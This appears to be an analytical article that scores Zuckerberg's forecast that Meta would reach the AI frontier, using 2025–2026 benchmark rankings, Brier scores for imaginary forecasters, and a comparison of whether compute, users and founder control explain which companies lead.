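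Chen notes that nobody had published independent tests of "Active Memory", or of "Active Focus", which Meta says keeps an agent working towards its goal when it meets obstacles. Muse Wonder Full is harder for outsiders to use than its rivals because Meta sells it only through its own coding product and the Muse app, so a business can't build it into its own software.

Artificial Analysis labelled September's unreleased version of Muse Spark 1.3 as a preview, scored the general release separately, and found the two one point apart. This makes the case quite different from that of Llama 4, although the unreleased preview may recall it.

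### How the forecasts turned out

Meta reached the frontier about when Zuckerberg said it would, though the exact date depends on the definition. Muse Spark was among the top five models in April, just over nine months after the memo. Meta looked worse on the memo's anniversary, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Muse Spark was 17 points behind it on the scale in use by July. Ten days later, Muse Spark 1.1 passed the 50-point threshold for a frontier model, and in September Artificial Analysis headed its report "Meta reaches the frontier". All of these dates fit Zuckerberg's forecast of "the next year or so", which was not easy to get right after Llama 4.

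No Meta model has taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta does not lead Arena or Kan and colleagues' benchmark of 206 specialist tasks. Meta has led individual tests, such as Vals AI's cybersecurity ranking, GDP.pdf and a test of banking tasks in September. But leading a single test is much easier. In October, five companies, including Moonshot, each led at least one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

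Meta did not have a lead, so it could not keep one for six months. Long leads seem possible, though. Anthropic was first or tied for first in every Artificial Analysis comparison described here from 10 July to 17 November, but it needed five different models to stay there.

Zuckerberg gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his claim. The table shows how three imaginary forecasters would have scored if they had written down probabilities in June 2025.

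| Forecast | Result | Believer | Moderate | Doubter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reaches the frontier in about a year | Yes | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| It leads a general index | No | 90% | 25% | 5% |
| It keeps the lead for six months | No | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The believer does worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The doubter, who dismissed Meta after Llama 4, loses nearly all his points on the one thing Zuckerberg actually predicted. Three forecasts about one company are too few to show who is the better forecaster, especially since they aren't independent: a company has to take the lead before it can keep it.

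### Are Meta's advantages enough?

Amazon, Microsoft and Apple have enormous profits and far more customers than any AI start-up. If money and distribution were enough, their own models should be near the top. None of their models was among the leading ones that Artificial Analysis named in its reports on Meta's releases between April and September, or in its October and November rankings.

Amazon has chips, data centres and the world's largest cloud business, and has sold its own Nova models since December 2024. It still put billions of dollars into Anthropic. Microsoft's first large in-house model entered LMArena's text ranking in 13th place when the company released a test version in August 2025. In tests Apple published in June 2025, its graders preferred OpenAI's year-old GPT-4o to Apple's own best model, and Apple later turned to Google for Siri.

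One can object that these companies weren't seriously trying. Apple has spent far less on data centres than the others. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI kept it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until October 2025. The objection is weaker for Amazon, but the company may have decided that owning part of Anthropic was a better use of its money. A defender of Zuckerberg could add that none of the three has a founder with voting control, so they lack the "company structure" he praised.

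Meta's own history is stronger evidence against that objection than any rival's. In April 2025 Meta had the advertising income, the billions of users, the glasses and the controlling founder, and it was trying hard, but it produced Llama 4, so the four grounds together were not enough. They may have helped Meta recover, since they let it hire the new researchers and build Prometheus, the gigawatt-scale data centre where it trained the Wonder models. But Meta also replaced its training methods and many of the people in charge, and one recovery can't show which change mattered most.

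### Are they necessary?

Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, has no social network and sells no glasses, but it has led the Artificial Analysis index for most of the second half of 2026. OpenAI also rents compute, and no founder controls it. The table shows what each company has, and the last column gives its best rank among developers on a broad index in 2026.

| Company | Owns compute on a large scale | Had a vast customer base before its AI products | Founders control the votes | Best place |
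|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | Planned | First |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | First |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | First |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Second |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Not among the leaders |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Not among the leaders |
| Apple | Less than the others | Yes | No | Not among the leaders |

Google's row in the table weakens Meta's claim to be uniquely positioned. Google has better models than Meta and every advantage the table lists for Meta, including founder control, since Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes in Google's parent company.

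Moonshot is even less like Meta, since it is a start-up with much less computing power. But its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, two points more than Muse Wonder did in December.

Some versions of the claim are false, because Anthropic has led without owning its chips or having billions of users. A company may still need a great deal of money and compute, whatever the source. Anthropic and OpenAI have both, and no company without them has taken first place.

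The seven companies in the table can't show whether Meta's advantages improve its chances. Of the five giants, one (20%) led a broad index in 2026, compared with both start-ups, which makes the advantages look harmful. But Anthropic and OpenAI are in the table because they succeeded, and counting the start-ups that failed could reverse the result. If forty start-ups had set out to build frontier models and only these two had ever led, their success rate would be 5%, and a giant would be four times as likely to lead as a start-up.

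The companies' results also aren't independent of one another. Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic and supply much of its compute, and Microsoft did the same for OpenAI. Anthropic, a start-up, took first place ahead of the giants' own models, but it used the giants' chips and some of their money.
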